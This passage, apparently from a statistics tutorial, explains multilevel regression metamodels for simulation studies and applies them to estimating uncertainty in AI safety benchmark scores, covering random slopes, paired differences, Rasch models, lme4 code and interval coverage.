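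In Gilbert and Miratrix's results for power, the ordinary regression had a residual variance of 50.8. In the two-level regression, 27.9 of this was variance between conditions and 23.0 was residual variance (the total differs slightly because of rounding). The smaller residual variance reduces the standard error of an average difference between estimators by about a third.

Fixed effects for the conditions would bring the same gain. But they would absorb all the differences between conditions, so the regression could no longer estimate the general effect of sample size or any other setting.

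### Datasets and random slopes

The two-level version begins with averages and so discards the results for individual datasets. The three-level version keeps them:

*Y*ᵢⱼₖ = β₀ⱼₖ + β₁ₖ·*adjusted*ᵢ + β₂ₖ·*interacted*ᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ

β₀ⱼₖ = δ₀ + **X**ₖ**Γ** + ν₀ₖ + ζⱼₖ

β₁ₖ = δ₁ + ν₁ₖ

β₂ₖ = δ₂ + ν₂ₖ

*Y*ᵢⱼₖ is the result of estimator *i* on dataset *j* in condition *k*, for instance 100 or 0 for power. β₀ⱼₖ is the baseline for that dataset. It contains the general level δ₀, the contribution of the settings, a random intercept ν₀ₖ for the condition and a random intercept ζⱼₖ for the dataset, with variance τ². The residual εᵢⱼₖ has variance σ². This example has no run-to-run noise, so the residual reflects how a particular dataset can suit one estimator better than another, like the item-by-model interaction in a benchmark.

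The last two lines contain the random slopes. The coefficient δ₁ is the average advantage of the adjusted estimator over the unadjusted one, and ν₁ₖ, which has variance ψ₁², is the difference between its advantage in condition *k* and that average. The corresponding quantities for the interacted estimator are δ₂, ν₂ₖ and ψ₂². The regression also allows ν₀ₖ, ν₁ₖ and ν₂ₖ to be correlated, so an estimator's advantage can be smaller in conditions that are easy for all the estimators.

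A two-level regression on averages cannot include these slopes. It has only one average for each estimator in each condition, so slopes and intercepts together could fit every average with no residual. The individual datasets provide the repetition needed to distinguish a lasting difference from chance.

The three-level version works for any measure that is an average over datasets. For bias, *Y* is the estimate minus the true effect. For coverage, *Y* is 1 if the confidence interval contains the true effect and 0 otherwise. Some measures, such as the true standard error (the spread of an estimator's estimates across datasets), are defined only for a collection of datasets. Gilbert and Miratrix recommend the two-level version for these, but show that regressing the squared errors often gives a good approximation.

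Random slopes can greatly increase the standard error of δ₁. Suppose there are *K* conditions with *J* datasets each. With random intercepts only, the squared standard error is roughly

2σ² / (*JK*)

With random slopes it becomes

(ψ₁² + 2σ²/*J*) / *K*

The extra term, ψ₁²/*K*, comes from the choice of conditions. If the adjusted estimator is much better in some conditions than in others, a different set of conditions would give a different average advantage. This term shrinks only with more conditions, not with more datasets per condition. In simulations, *The Effects of Misspecifying the Random Part of Multilevel Models* found that treating a varying slope as fixed distorts the standard error of its coefficient.

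### The effect of covariate adjustment on power

Gilbert and Miratrix varied five settings: the sample size, the size of the treatment effect, the proportion of participants treated, the correlation between covariate and outcome, and the strength of the interaction between covariate and treatment. Each setting had three values, which gives 243 conditions. They generated 100 datasets per condition and applied three estimators to each dataset, for a total of 24,300 datasets and 72,900 results. Their power analysis uses only the 162 conditions with a nonzero treatment effect, which account for 16,200 datasets and 48,600 results.

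Adjusting for the covariate raised power by an average of 12.2 percentage points (standard error 0.83, 95% confidence interval 10.6 to 13.8). The interacted estimator raised power by a similar amount, 12.5 points on average.

Both gains varied widely between conditions. The variance of the adjusted estimator's slope was 101, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points. Gilbert and Miratrix express this as a prediction interval, which covers the likely gain in a single condition, not the average over many. The calculation adds the slope variance to the squared standard error of the average:

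12.22 ± 1.96 × √(101.01 + 0.83²)

The result runs from about −7 to +32 points, so the gain in power from adjustment in a particular trial might be zero or 25 points. Someone who read only the average and its standard error could easily conclude that the gain is always 10 to 14 points.

The lower end of that interval calls for some caution. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put about 11% of conditions (18 of the 162) below zero, but Gilbert and Miratrix report that the estimated gains were nearly always positive, with occasional losses of a few points when samples were small and 90% of participants received the treatment. The interval extends to −7 mainly because it has to be symmetrical. Power cannot exceed 100%, so in conditions where all three estimators already detect nearly every effect, the gains cluster near zero instead of spreading evenly around the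 average.

Gilbert and Miratrix prefer to plot the middle 95% of the conditions' own estimated gains, a range that can be lopsided, unlike the prediction interval. These gains are empirical Bayes estimates, so the regression moves each one towards the average, and moves it further when the data for that condition are noisy. Their reliability was 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the regression moved them very little.

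When Gilbert and Miratrix let the gain depend on the five settings, the slope variance fell by half, to 51, and the prediction interval narrowed from 39 points to 28. The correlation between covariate and outcome mattered most. The published coefficients imply an average gain of 5.8 points for a correlation of 0.3, 11.1 points for 0.5 and 19.8 points for 0.7. Statistical theory predicts this pattern, because a covariate that is only weakly correlated with the outcome can't make the estimate much more precise. Much of the remaining variation came from conditions with power near 100%.

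Results on the other measures varied less across conditions. Adjustment changed the false-positive rate by only a few points in either direction and did not introduce bias. It also reduced the typical error of the estimate, and when the covariate correlated at 0.7 with the outcome, this error fell throughout the middle 95% of conditions. A researcher with a good covariate can therefore expect a more precise estimate in almost any of these settings, although the gain in power is hard to predict.

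### Correlation within a dataset

The variance between datasets in the power regression was 970, and the residual variance was 592. Two estimators applied to the same dataset share the first but not the second, so within a condition their results have a correlation of

970 / (970 + 592) = 0.62

If one estimator detects the effect in a given dataset, the others probably do too. An analysis that treats the 48,600 results as independent ignores this.

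The figure of 0.62 is a compromise, because the regression assumes the same correlation for every pair of estimators. The adjusted and interacted estimators are similar and probably agree more often with each other than either does with the unadjusted one. A sign of this is that the published variances imply a correlation of 1.00 between the two random slopes, meaning that the gains of both estimators vary together perfectly across conditions. An estimate at the limit of the possible range usually means that the regression contains more separate random effects than the data can support. This has little effect on the comparison with the unadjusted estimator, but a prediction interval for the difference between the adjusted and interacted estimators would be hard to trust. AI models from one developer could cause the same problem.

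### When the extra level makes a difference

A simpler way to get the average gain alone is to subtract the unadjusted estimator's power from the adjusted estimator's in each of the 162 conditions and average the differences. This would give the same 12.2 points, and the published variances imply the same standard error, 0.83. Gilbert and Miratrix also fitted ordinary regressions to the averaged results, with standard errors that allow for the shared conditions. The coefficients were identical to those of the matching three-level regression because every estimator was applied to every dataset, and the standard errors were similar.

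The three-level version also estimates how much the true gain varies between conditions. The raw spread of the 162 gains overstates this variation because each gain comes from only 100 datasets, so it contains some chance error. The correction is small in this study, lowering the standard deviation from about 10.6 points to 10.1. With 5 datasets per condition, the raw standard deviation would be about 18 points, and most of the apparent variation would be noise. The method is therefore most useful when each condition has few datasets, for example because the simulations are expensive.

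### Three standard errors for one difference

In an appendix, Gilbert and Miratrix use the bootstrap to check what the standard errors of the different regressions measure. The bootstrap imitates a repetition of the study by drawing units at random from the existing results, allowing repeats, until the new collection is as large as the original. They recalculate the difference between two estimators for many such collections, and the standard deviation of these differences is the bootstrap standard error.

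The answer depends on which units the researcher draws. Gilbert and Miratrix tried all three possibilities.

When Gilbert and Miratrix drew from the 72,900 individual results, the bootstrap reproduced the standard errors of the ordinary regression. Drawing single results breaks up the datasets, so a bootstrap sample might include the adjusted estimator's result for an easy dataset without the unadjusted estimator's result for the same one. Differences in difficulty between datasets then no longer cancel when the estimators are compared. Gilbert and Miratrix regard this procedure as generally invalid because the results within a dataset are not independent.

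Resampling the 24,300 datasets, with the three results for each dataset kept together, reproduced the standard errors of the regression with random intercepts. Keeping the results together cancels the difficulty of each dataset when they are compared. But each resample contains about 100 datasets from every condition, so the variation between conditions has almost no influence on the average.

Resampling whole conditions from the 243, with all the datasets in each, reproduced the standard errors of the regression with random slopes. A resample might by chance contain many conditions with a strong covariate and few with a weak one, which changes the average gain from adjustment.

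Using the variances published for power, we can roughly calculate how much the three standard errors differ. The third value in the table is Gilbert and Miratrix's own, and the other two come from the formulas above, with the variance between conditions counted as part of the residual.

| Units in the bootstrap | Matching regression | What changes in an imagined repetition | Standard error of the 12.2-point gain |
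|---|---|---|---|
| Individual results | Ordinary | Every result separately | About 0.45 |
| Datasets | Random intercepts | The datasets, but not the conditions | About 0.28 |
| Conditions | Random slopes | The conditions and their datasets | 0.83 |

The random-intercept value is right for a researcher who wants the average gain over exactly these 162 conditions, and it would fall towards zero as the number of datasets grew. The random-slope value is right for a researcher who wants to generalise to similar, unsimulated conditions, and it would stay near 0.79 even with unlimited datasets. The ordinary regression's value is too large for the first purpose and too small for the second. Gilbert and Miratrix recommend random slopes because most simulation studies aim to support advice for conditions they did not test.

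### Limitations

Gilbert and Miratrix list several limitations, one of which is that the regression assumes normally distributed random effects, but the gains in power are plainly not normally distributed. They cite research in which multilevel regression works well despite such departures. That is reassuring for the average gain and its standard error, but less so for the prediction interval, which depends directly on the shape of the distribution.

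A related problem is that a linear regression for a yes-or-no outcome can predict impossible values, as with Barton's negative waiting time. Gilbert and Miratrix chose linear regression because percentage points are easy to interpret and because logistic regressions with random effects take much longer to fit to so many results. Their published coefficients predict a power of 107.8% for the unadjusted estimator with 500 participants, a true effect of 0.4 and the other settings at their reference values. The random intercept for that condition can lower the prediction, but it then has to compensate for a regression of the wrong shape.

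Gilbert and Miratrix also warn that a researcher running a simulation can easily generate more datasets until even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Random slopes offer some protection, since their standard error stops shrinking unless the researcher adds conditions too. Researchers can also try several metamodels and report the most favourable one, and a study with many measures and settings involves many tests. Gilbert and Miratrix suggest publishing the analysis plan in advance and repeating the simulation with a different random seed. They consider the method unnecessary for studies of a single estimator, where there is no difference between estimators to compare across conditions.

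### Conditions that nobody sampled

The random-slope standard error is calculated as if the conditions were a random sample from a larger population, but Gilbert and Miratrix chose their 243 conditions as a regular grid. They acknowledge that there may be no "natural superpopulation" of conditions to sample from, but they think the variation across the tested conditions is still useful for interpreting the results.

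This is reasonable as a description of the grid, because readers should not expect the average gain from adjustment to hold everywhere if the gain varies by 10 points between the tested conditions. But it is a weaker basis for a standard error, because the average depends on which conditions are in the grid. Without the conditions in which the covariate had a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, the average gain would have been about 8.5 points instead of 12.2. That change is more than four times the standard error of 0.83, which does not cover ordinary decisions like this about which values to simulate.

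Simulation researchers can avoid part of the problem by drawing the conditions at random. Harwell and colleagues recommend Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into equal slices and draws one value from each slice, so the conditions cover the range evenly. The larger population is then every combination of values within the chosen ranges, which makes it clear what generalising to that population means. The researcher still has to choose the ranges, and a study that allowed correlations only up to 0.5 would again find a smaller gain.

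## The same regression written for AI evaluation

Almost every term in Gilbert and Miratrix's three-level regression has a counterpart in a safety benchmark. The examples in the table come from the small benchmark with AI models A, B and C.

| Simulation study | AI evaluation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | AI model | A, B or C |
| Simulated dataset | Item | One harmful prompt |
| Simulation condition | Task | Cybercrime |
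| Random slope: an estimator's advantage varies between conditions | Task-by-model interaction | B does relatively well on cybercrime |
| Residual: one dataset happens to suit one estimator | Item-by-model interaction | B fails item 3, which A passes |
| No counterpart | Run | A second attempt at the same prompt |

### Where the correspondence breaks

The simulation's regression needs no level below the dataset, but an evaluation's regression needs one for runs, even if the random seed is fixed. Wang points out that a fixed seed reproduces an answer only while the AI model stays exactly the same. Even then, it yields only one of the answers the AI model might have given, which doesn't show how often the others would occur.

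The coefficients for tasks also lose their causal meaning. Gilbert and Miratrix can say that a larger sample caused an increase in power because they set the sample size themselves and kept everything else the same. Evaluators don't have this control when they compare tasks. Cybercrime prompts may also be longer or more technical than misinformation prompts, or come from a different author, and any of these differences could explain a higher violation rate. Differences between AI models are easier to interpret causally because the evaluator gives every model the same items.

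Safety results are usually yes or no, and often nearly all the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed answers to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories. The safe rate was 94%, and the variation was concentrated in the other 6%, where the judges disagreed. A yes-or-no result with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.02 for a violation rate of 2% and 0.24 for a rate of 40%. A linear regression that assumes the same run-to-run variance for every AI model therefore tends to overstate the uncertainty about a very safe model and understate it for an unsafe one.

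### The regression

With *i* for the AI model, *j* for the item, *k* for the task that contains the item and *r* for the run, the linear version is

*Y*ᵢⱼₖᵣ = αᵢ + *t*ₖ + *d*ⱼ + *u*ᵢₖ + *w*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼₖᵣ

*Y* is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The fixed effect αᵢ is the expected violation rate of AI model *i* over tasks and items like those in the benchmark. The other terms are random effects with mean zero.

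| Term | What it represents | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| *t*ₖ | Task *k* draws more or fewer unsafe answers from all AI models | σ_t² |
| *d*ⱼ | Item *j* draws more or fewer than other items in its task | σ_d² |
| *u*ᵢₖ | AI model *i* is unusually safe or unsafe on task *k* | σ_u² |
| *w*ᵢⱼ | AI model *i* is unusually safe or unsafe on item *j* | σ_w² |
| *e*ᵢⱼₖᵣ | Chance in a single run | σ_e² |

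The term *u*ᵢₖ has the same role as the random slopes in the simulation study, but in a simpler form. It assumes that every AI model's results vary equally between tasks and that no two AI models share particular strengths. Gilbert and Miratrix let the intercepts and slopes have different variances and be correlated, which takes six parameters for three estimators. The same freedom for 20 AI models would take 210, far too many to estimate from a benchmark with ten tasks. However, two AI models from one developer may have similar weaknesses, and the simpler form will then overstate the uncertainty in the difference between them.

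Messing's regression is the closest published version. It has random effects for items and for different wordings of the prompt, and fixed effects for AI models and for temperature. Messing uses fixed effects because evaluators usually choose AI models deliberately and don't want to generalise to a wider population of them. The regression also has separate terms for effects specific to one combination of item, wording, temperature and AI model, and for random variation between repeats of that combination.

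Messing uses "model" to mean different things in different applications. In the AILuminate analysis, an item is a prompt together with one AI model's answer, and the fixed effects are for three AI judges. Only the analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compares the AI models under test in the way described here.

### Log-odds and the Rasch model

The logistic version puts the same terms on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an unsafe answer:

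log(*p*ᵢⱼₖ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼₖ)) = αᵢ + *t*ₖ + *d*ⱼ + *u*ᵢₖ + *w*ᵢⱼ

Every predicted probability now lies between 0 and 1. The regression no longer has a run term, because each run is like a coin toss with probability *p*, and *p* determines its variance.

If the benchmark has no separate tasks and no item-by-model interaction, only two terms remain:

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = αᵢ + *d*ⱼ

Replacing αᵢ with θᵢ and *d*ⱼ with −δⱼ gives θᵢ − δⱼ, the formula behind CAISI's capability score. Psychometricians call this the Rasch model, or one-parameter logistic model, and it is the simplest form of IRT. It is a logistic regression with both interactions set to zero, and it can treat the items as fixed or random effects. For a violation rate, θᵢ is the AI model's tendency to answer unsafely rather than its ability.

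Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, start from repeated runs and arrive at the Rasch model. They give each prompt its own probability that a given AI model will answer it correctly, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each run is then a coin toss with that probability. They show that, for a single AI model, estimating each prompt's probability directly is equivalent to estimating its Rasch difficulty.

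The equivalence fails once several AI models share one Rasch fit, because each item then has a single difficulty for all of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that a question can be easy for one AI model and hard for another, and that evaluators should measure difficulty for the AI model they are testing. The term *w*ᵢⱼ in the regression above allows an item's difficulty to differ between AI models.

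A log-odds coefficient is harder to interpret than a difference in rates because the change in rate it implies depends on the starting rate. Suppose that switching from one AI model to another changes the log-odds of an unsafe answer by −0.69, which halves the odds. The violation rate would then fall from 50% to 33% on one item, but only from 2% to 1% on another.

Averaging over items also makes the change in odds look smaller. For example, an AI model might have log-odds of violation of −4 on a typical item, with a standard deviation of 2 across items. Its violation rate would be 1.8% on the typical item but 6.8% on average, because a minority of items with high rates pull up the average. Halving the odds on every item would lower the average rate to 4.1%, but the odds calculated from the two averages would fall by only 41%. To report a difference in violation rates, an evaluator should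 average the predicted probabilities over all items rather than convert the coefficient directly.

Linear and logistic regression can lead to the same main finding. In Messing's linear analysis of MMLU, differences between items within a subject made up 72% of the variance of the average score. In the logistic version, they were again the largest component, at 71%. But the share due to prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, so the smaller components depend more on which regression is used. A safety benchmark with a violation rate of 2% is a harder case for the linear version than this test, where accuracy was about 84%.

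Very safe AI models are a problem for the logistic version too. If an AI model never gives an unsafe answer, its best-fitting log-odds of an unsafe answer are minus infinity. A Bayesian regression avoids this by using a prior distribution that makes extreme values unlikely, but the estimate for that AI model then depends heavily on the prior.

### The variance of a score and of a difference

The linear version makes it easy to see what determines a standard error. Suppose a benchmark has *K* tasks of equal size and *J* items in all, and each AI model gets *R* runs per item. The score is the average of all *JR* results. Averaging *n* independent draws divides their variance by *n*, and the variances of independent terms add up. The score contains *K* draws of each task term, *J* draws of each item term and *JR* draws of the run term, so

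Var(score) = (σ_t² + σ_u²)/*K* + (σ_d² + σ_w²)/*J* + σ_e²/(*JR*)

Now subtract the scores of two AI models that answered the same items. Both scores contain the same *t*ₖ and *d*ⱼ, which cancel. The remaining terms are separate draws for each AI model, so their variances count twice:

Var(difference) = 2 × [σ_u²/*K* + σ_w²/*J* + σ_e²/(*JR*)]

Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for a single AI model on a benchmark without tasks. With *n* prompts and *k* runs per prompt, the variance of the score is

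σ²/*n* + (μ − μ² − σ²)/(*nk*)

Their σ² corresponds to σ_d² + σ_w², since we cannot tell from one AI model's results whether a prompt is hard for every model or only for that one. The numerator of the other part is the run variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a prompt with probability *p* and averages to μ − μ² − σ² over all prompts. So for yes-or-no results, the components for one AI model must add up to μ(1 − μ).

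### A worked example

For example, a benchmark might have 200 items, no division into tasks, and variances of 0.08 for items, 0.04 for the item-by-model interaction and 0.06 for runs. These variances add up to 0.18, which is consistent with a violation rate of about 24%.

With one run per item, the variance of a single score is 0.18/200 = 0.0009, and the standard error is 0.030, or 3 percentage points. Ignoring the pairing would mean adding the variances of two such scores, which gives a standard error of √0.0018 = 0.042 for their difference. With pairing, the variance of the difference is 2 × (0.04 + 0.06)/200 = 0.0010, and the standard error is 0.032. The formula Miller uses for paired scores gives the same result, with a correlation of 0.08/0.18 = 0.44 between the two AI models' item scores.

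Five runs per item reduce the run variance from 0.06 to 0.012, and the paired standard error falls to 0.023. More runs would help little, because the item-by-model interaction alone keeps the standard error from falling below 0.020. In Wang's data from tests of correctness, run-to-run noise in paired differences was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, as it is in this example. Repeated runs are most useful in this situation.

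New items can still be a better use of the budget. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference δ in 80% of evaluations, at the usual 5% significance level. In the notation used here, it is

*J* = 7.85 × (2σ_w² + 2σ_e²/*R*)/δ²

To detect a difference of 5 points, the evaluator needs 628 items with one run each, or 327 items with five runs each. With five runs, each AI model must give 1,635 answers instead of 628. Repeated runs make sense mainly when good items are scarce or expensive to write.

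If the 200 items are divided into ten tasks of 20, with a task-by-model variance of 0.01, an AI model's violation rate on a particular task departs from its usual level with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. This adds 2 × 0.01/10 = 0.002 to the paired variance, almost four times the sum of the other terms with five runs. The standard error more than doubles, from 0.023 to 0.050.

An evaluator could easily miss this. If the regression has no task-by-model term, the extra variation is mostly counted in the item-by-model component, which the formula divides by 200 items instead of ten tasks. The reported standard error would be about 0.025, half the correct figure.

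Adding items to the same ten tasks cannot bring the standard error below 0.045. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take more than 60 tasks, however many items each one had. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same argument about AI judges. If some judges favour some AI models, that bias is the same on every item, so only adding judges reduces it.

A task-by-model term of this size is realistic. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, the interaction between AI model and benchmark made up about 59% of the total random variance. The standard error can leave this term out if the claim is about which AI model is safer on average over exactly these ten tasks, but it needs to include the term if the claim is about harmful requests more broadly.

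For the fixed-benchmark score, the items don't change either, so only the run variance contributes to the error. The standard error of a single score is √(0.06/200) = 0.017 with one run and 0.008 with five.

| Standard error | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, generalised | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Difference, ignoring pairing | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| Paired difference | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Paired difference, with task-by-model variance | 0.055 | 0.050 |
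| Single score, fixed benchmark | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Paired difference, fixed benchmark | 0.024 | 0.011 |

With five runs, the standard error of a paired difference can be 0.011, 0.023 or 0.050, depending on how far the evaluator wants to generalise. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on repeated runs as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

### When whole passes go wrong

All these formulas assume that chance affects each item independently. We can check this assumption against Zhang and colleagues' results. They ran four open models 50 times on every prompt of four benchmarks and reported the gap between the best and worst single passes through each benchmark.

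On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the published standard errors for Qwen 2.5 7B imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for single-pass scores. The best and worst of 50 passes should then differ by about 2.3 points, which matches the reported gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives about 3 points, but the reported gap was 18.6 points.

Independent chance on each problem is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. More likely, something affected many answers in the same pass, such as a technical fault or a change in the set-up. An evaluator who ran only one pass could not have detected the problem. The regression can represent an influence shared across a pass with a random effect for each pass. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) similarly recommends one random intercept for the session and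 another for the item.

When the assumption does hold, comparing the overall scores of a few passes is an inefficient way to estimate run-to-run noise. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five coin-toss answers each, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from disagreements within each question. The regression uses these disagreements, so it can estimate the run variance well from only a few runs per item.

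### What one run per cell cannot show

An evaluation with only one run per cell (a pairing of AI model and item) cannot estimate *w*ᵢⱼ and *e*ᵢⱼₖᵣ separately, as in Hardy and colleagues' analysis of public leaderboards.

| Design | What the results can separate |
|---|---|
| One AI model, one run | Nothing: items, interaction and runs are combined |
| One AI model, several runs | Runs from the rest |
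| Several AI models, one run | Items from the rest |
| Several AI models, several runs | Items, interaction and runs |

Having several items in each task also makes it possible to estimate the task-by-model interaction, even with one run per item.

With one run per cell, the evaluator in the worked example without tasks could estimate only the combined variance of interaction and runs, 0.10. That is enough to calculate the paired standard error of 0.032, but not to predict how much five runs per cell would reduce it. The standard error would stay at 0.032 if the variance were all interaction, and fall to 0.014 if it were all run-to-run chance. The evaluator also could not calculate the standard error of the fixed-benchmark score.

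Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) faced this problem one level up in *DEPART*, where they had a single average score for each combination of AI model, benchmark and language. They tested seven open AI models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. Their regression has random interactions for every pair of these factors but no three-way interaction, which would represent, for instance, one AI model's special weakness on one benchmark in one language. They explain that one score per combination is not enough to separate that interaction from the residual.

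For the reasoning benchmarks, the residual had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, partly because of chance in the questions and runs. One of the benchmarks, MGSM, has 250 problems per language, so the textbook standard error of a score is at most 3.2 points. On a benchmark of that size, this chance variation would explain at most a quarter of the residual variance (3.2²/6.5²). Most of the rest could be a real three-way interaction, although a poor fit of the regression would look the same. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their normal distribution for the scores is only approximate near 0% and 100%.

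*DEPART* also shows a large task-by-model interaction. On tests of knowledge and understanding, differences between AI models made up 67% of the variance and the interaction between benchmark and AI model 14%. On reasoning tests, the AI models accounted for 13% and the interaction for 46%. The interaction on reasoning tests had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, compared with 5.7 points for the AI models' general level. By the formula for a paired difference, the interaction alone gives a standard error of about 7 points when two AI models are compared on six reasoning benchmarks and the conclusion is meant to extend to other reasoning benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single score for multilingual reasoning is misleading and that evaluators should report each benchmark separately.

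Repeated runs help only if the regression uses them. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) describes a dataset with repeated answers, but its main regression has no interaction terms. The residual therefore combines interaction effects with run-to-run variation and, according to the paper, should not be described as pure repeat noise.

### Fitting the regression

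The linear version takes a few lines of code in the R package lme4, which Gilbert and Miratrix, Messing, and Lin all use. The table `runs` has one row per run, and every item needs a label that no other task uses.

```r
library(lme4)

fit <- lmer(
  unsafe ~ 0 + ai_model +
    (1 | task) + (1 | item) +
    (1 | task:ai_model) + (1 | item:ai_model),
  data = runs
)

summary(fit)
```

The term `0 + ai_model` gives each AI model its own violation rate. Each expression in brackets adds one batch of random effects, and the residual is the run variance. The logistic version uses `glmer` instead of `lmer` and adds the argument `family = binomial`. If there is only one run per cell, the formula has to omit `item:ai_model`. If that term is left in, the linear version stops with an error, but the logistic version may run and print a variance with little meaning.

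Large regressions of this kind do not always work in lme4. Uppadhyay and colleagues chose a Bayesian fit because the standard software often fails to find a solution when many combinations have only one result. A simpler analysis may be enough when all groups are the same size, because Lin notes that averaging the repeated results first is then mathematically equivalent to a multilevel regression. For two AI models with complete data and items that are not grouped into tasks, the paired differences between item averages therefore give the same answer as the regression.

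One reason to prefer the regression is that it can handle missing results. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners' answers, gives a simulated example in which randomly deleting 3% of the ratings changed no variance component by more than 0.001.

The output needs careful reading, and several points are worth checking:

- Find out whether the coefficients are differences in rates or in log-odds. A coefficient of −0.69 means a halving of the odds in a logistic regression and an impossible drop of 69 points for an AI model with a 20% violation rate in a linear one.

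- Look at the formula before interpreting the residual. It contains every interaction that the formula leaves out.

- Count the units behind each variance. The tutorial's example has only three AI models, and the 95% interval for the variance between them runs from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the interaction between AI models and the answers they rated, which rests on many more combinations, is only 0.126 to 0.191.

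- Don't take agreement between runs as proof of a reliable score. Every set-up in that example was highly consistent from run to run, with agreement of at least 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the AI models disagreed about which answers were better, and this was the largest source of error.

- Be suspicious of a variance of exactly zero. It often means that the data are too few to measure a component, not that the component is absent.

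- Ask the software for the difference between two AI models and its standard error. Combining the two standard errors printed beside their rates ignores the pairing.

- Check how the regression weights tasks of unequal size. With 400 cybercrime prompts and 50 weapons prompts, the estimated rate will lie somewhere between the average over prompts and the average over tasks. Where it lies depends on the estimated variances, so an evaluator who wants one of those averages should calculate it explicitly.

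- Treat percentages of variance as descriptions of one particular set of AI models. Adding a very unsafe AI model to the comparison would raise the share due to AI models and lower the share due to items, even if the items varied as much as before.

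## Tests on simulated data, where the true answer is known

The standard errors in the worked example come from formulas that assume, among other things, many independent items and accurate estimates of the variance components. To check whether 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, a researcher has to know that value and repeat the evaluation many times. This isn't possible with real benchmarks, because nobody knows an AI model's violation rate over all the cybercrime prompts that people might write. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true rate and can count how many of thousands of intervals contain it.

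The researcher also chooses how to generate the simulated items, usually by drawing them at random from a convenient distribution, so the simulation can't show whether a real benchmark's prompts are unusual. If a method's intervals cover the true value too rarely even when its assumptions hold, they will probably do no better on real data, but good coverage in a simulation doesn't guarantee good coverage on a real benchmark.

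### Independent items

Bowyer and colleagues began with the simplest case, in which one AI model answers unrelated questions. They drew a true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, then marked each question correct with that probability. They used tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each test size, they drew 100 true accuracies and simulated 200 datasets per accuracy, for a total of 80,000 datasets.

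The 92.5% coverage at 100 questions, mentioned earlier, comes from this test. The paper plots the results for smaller datasets as curves, but we can calculate the coverage directly from how the data are generated.

| Questions | Coverage of the textbook 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% |

Most of the shortfall comes from the zero-width intervals that result when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. This happens in half of the datasets with three questions and in 2% of those with 100.

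Safety benchmarks produce such datasets more often because their violation rates are low. If an AI model's true violation rate is 2%, then 13% of random sets of 100 items will contain no violations, and the textbook interval will contain the true rate only 87% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate. For no violations in 100 items, it runs from 0% to 3.7%. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior that treats all rates as equally likely and updates it with the results, which gives almost the same range. When the true violation rate is 2%, both intervals contain it 95% of the time.

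In the main test, however, the Bayesian interval had an unfair advantage, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that it uses as its prior. When the two match, a correctly calculated 95% Bayesian interval must contain the truth 95% of the time on average, however few questions there are. The result therefore confirms that the code works, but it is no evidence that the method would do well elsewhere. The Wilson interval's good performance is more informative because that interval uses no prior. The textbook interval's failure is still a real fault, since a valid 95% confidence interval should contain the truth at least 95% of the time whatever the true accuracy is.

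Bowyer and colleagues addressed the problem in an appendix by keeping the uniform prior for the analysis but drawing the true accuracies from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide for small datasets, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. Tests with the accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, using 3,000 datasets each, gave similar results. Overly wide intervals are a fairly mild failure, because they make the evaluator more cautious than necessary.

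### Items grouped into tasks

In the clustered test, each task has its own accuracy θₜ, which varies around the AI model's overall accuracy θ:

θₜ ~ Beta(*d*θ, *d*(1 − θ))

The Beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and *d* controls how close the task accuracies stay to θ. The intraclass correlation between answers in one task is 1/(1 + *d*). Bowyer and colleagues drew *d* from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, whose median is 0.69, so half of the simulated benchmarks had a correlation above 0.59.

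Neither the textbook interval nor the interval based on the clustered standard error that Miller recommends reached its stated coverage with small datasets. The clustered formula corrects for the dependence between questions in the same task, but not for having few tasks. In the extreme case where an AI model passed either all or none of the questions in each task, 100 questions in ten tasks would contain no more information than ten independent questions. The clustered formula would correctly give the standard error for ten observations, but the resulting interval would still cover the truth only 77% of the time, as in the table above.

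Of the intervals tested, only the Bayesian one based on a clustered regression had the right coverage at every sample size. However, the simulated truth again came from the method's own prior, which gave it an advantage. In the appendix, Bowyer and colleagues removed part of this advantage by trying other distributions and fixed values for θ, but in the fixed-value tests they still drew *d* from Gamma(1, 1), which the analysis assumes.

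This matters because that prior almost excludes weak clustering, giving a probability of about 1 in 8,000 to an intraclass correlation below 0.1. The published code draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the results, so typically only one or two candidates would have a correlation that low. For a benchmark whose tasks differ only slightly, the interval could be too wide, and the code might approximate it badly. An evaluator can fix this by choosing a prior that gives more probability to weaker correlations.

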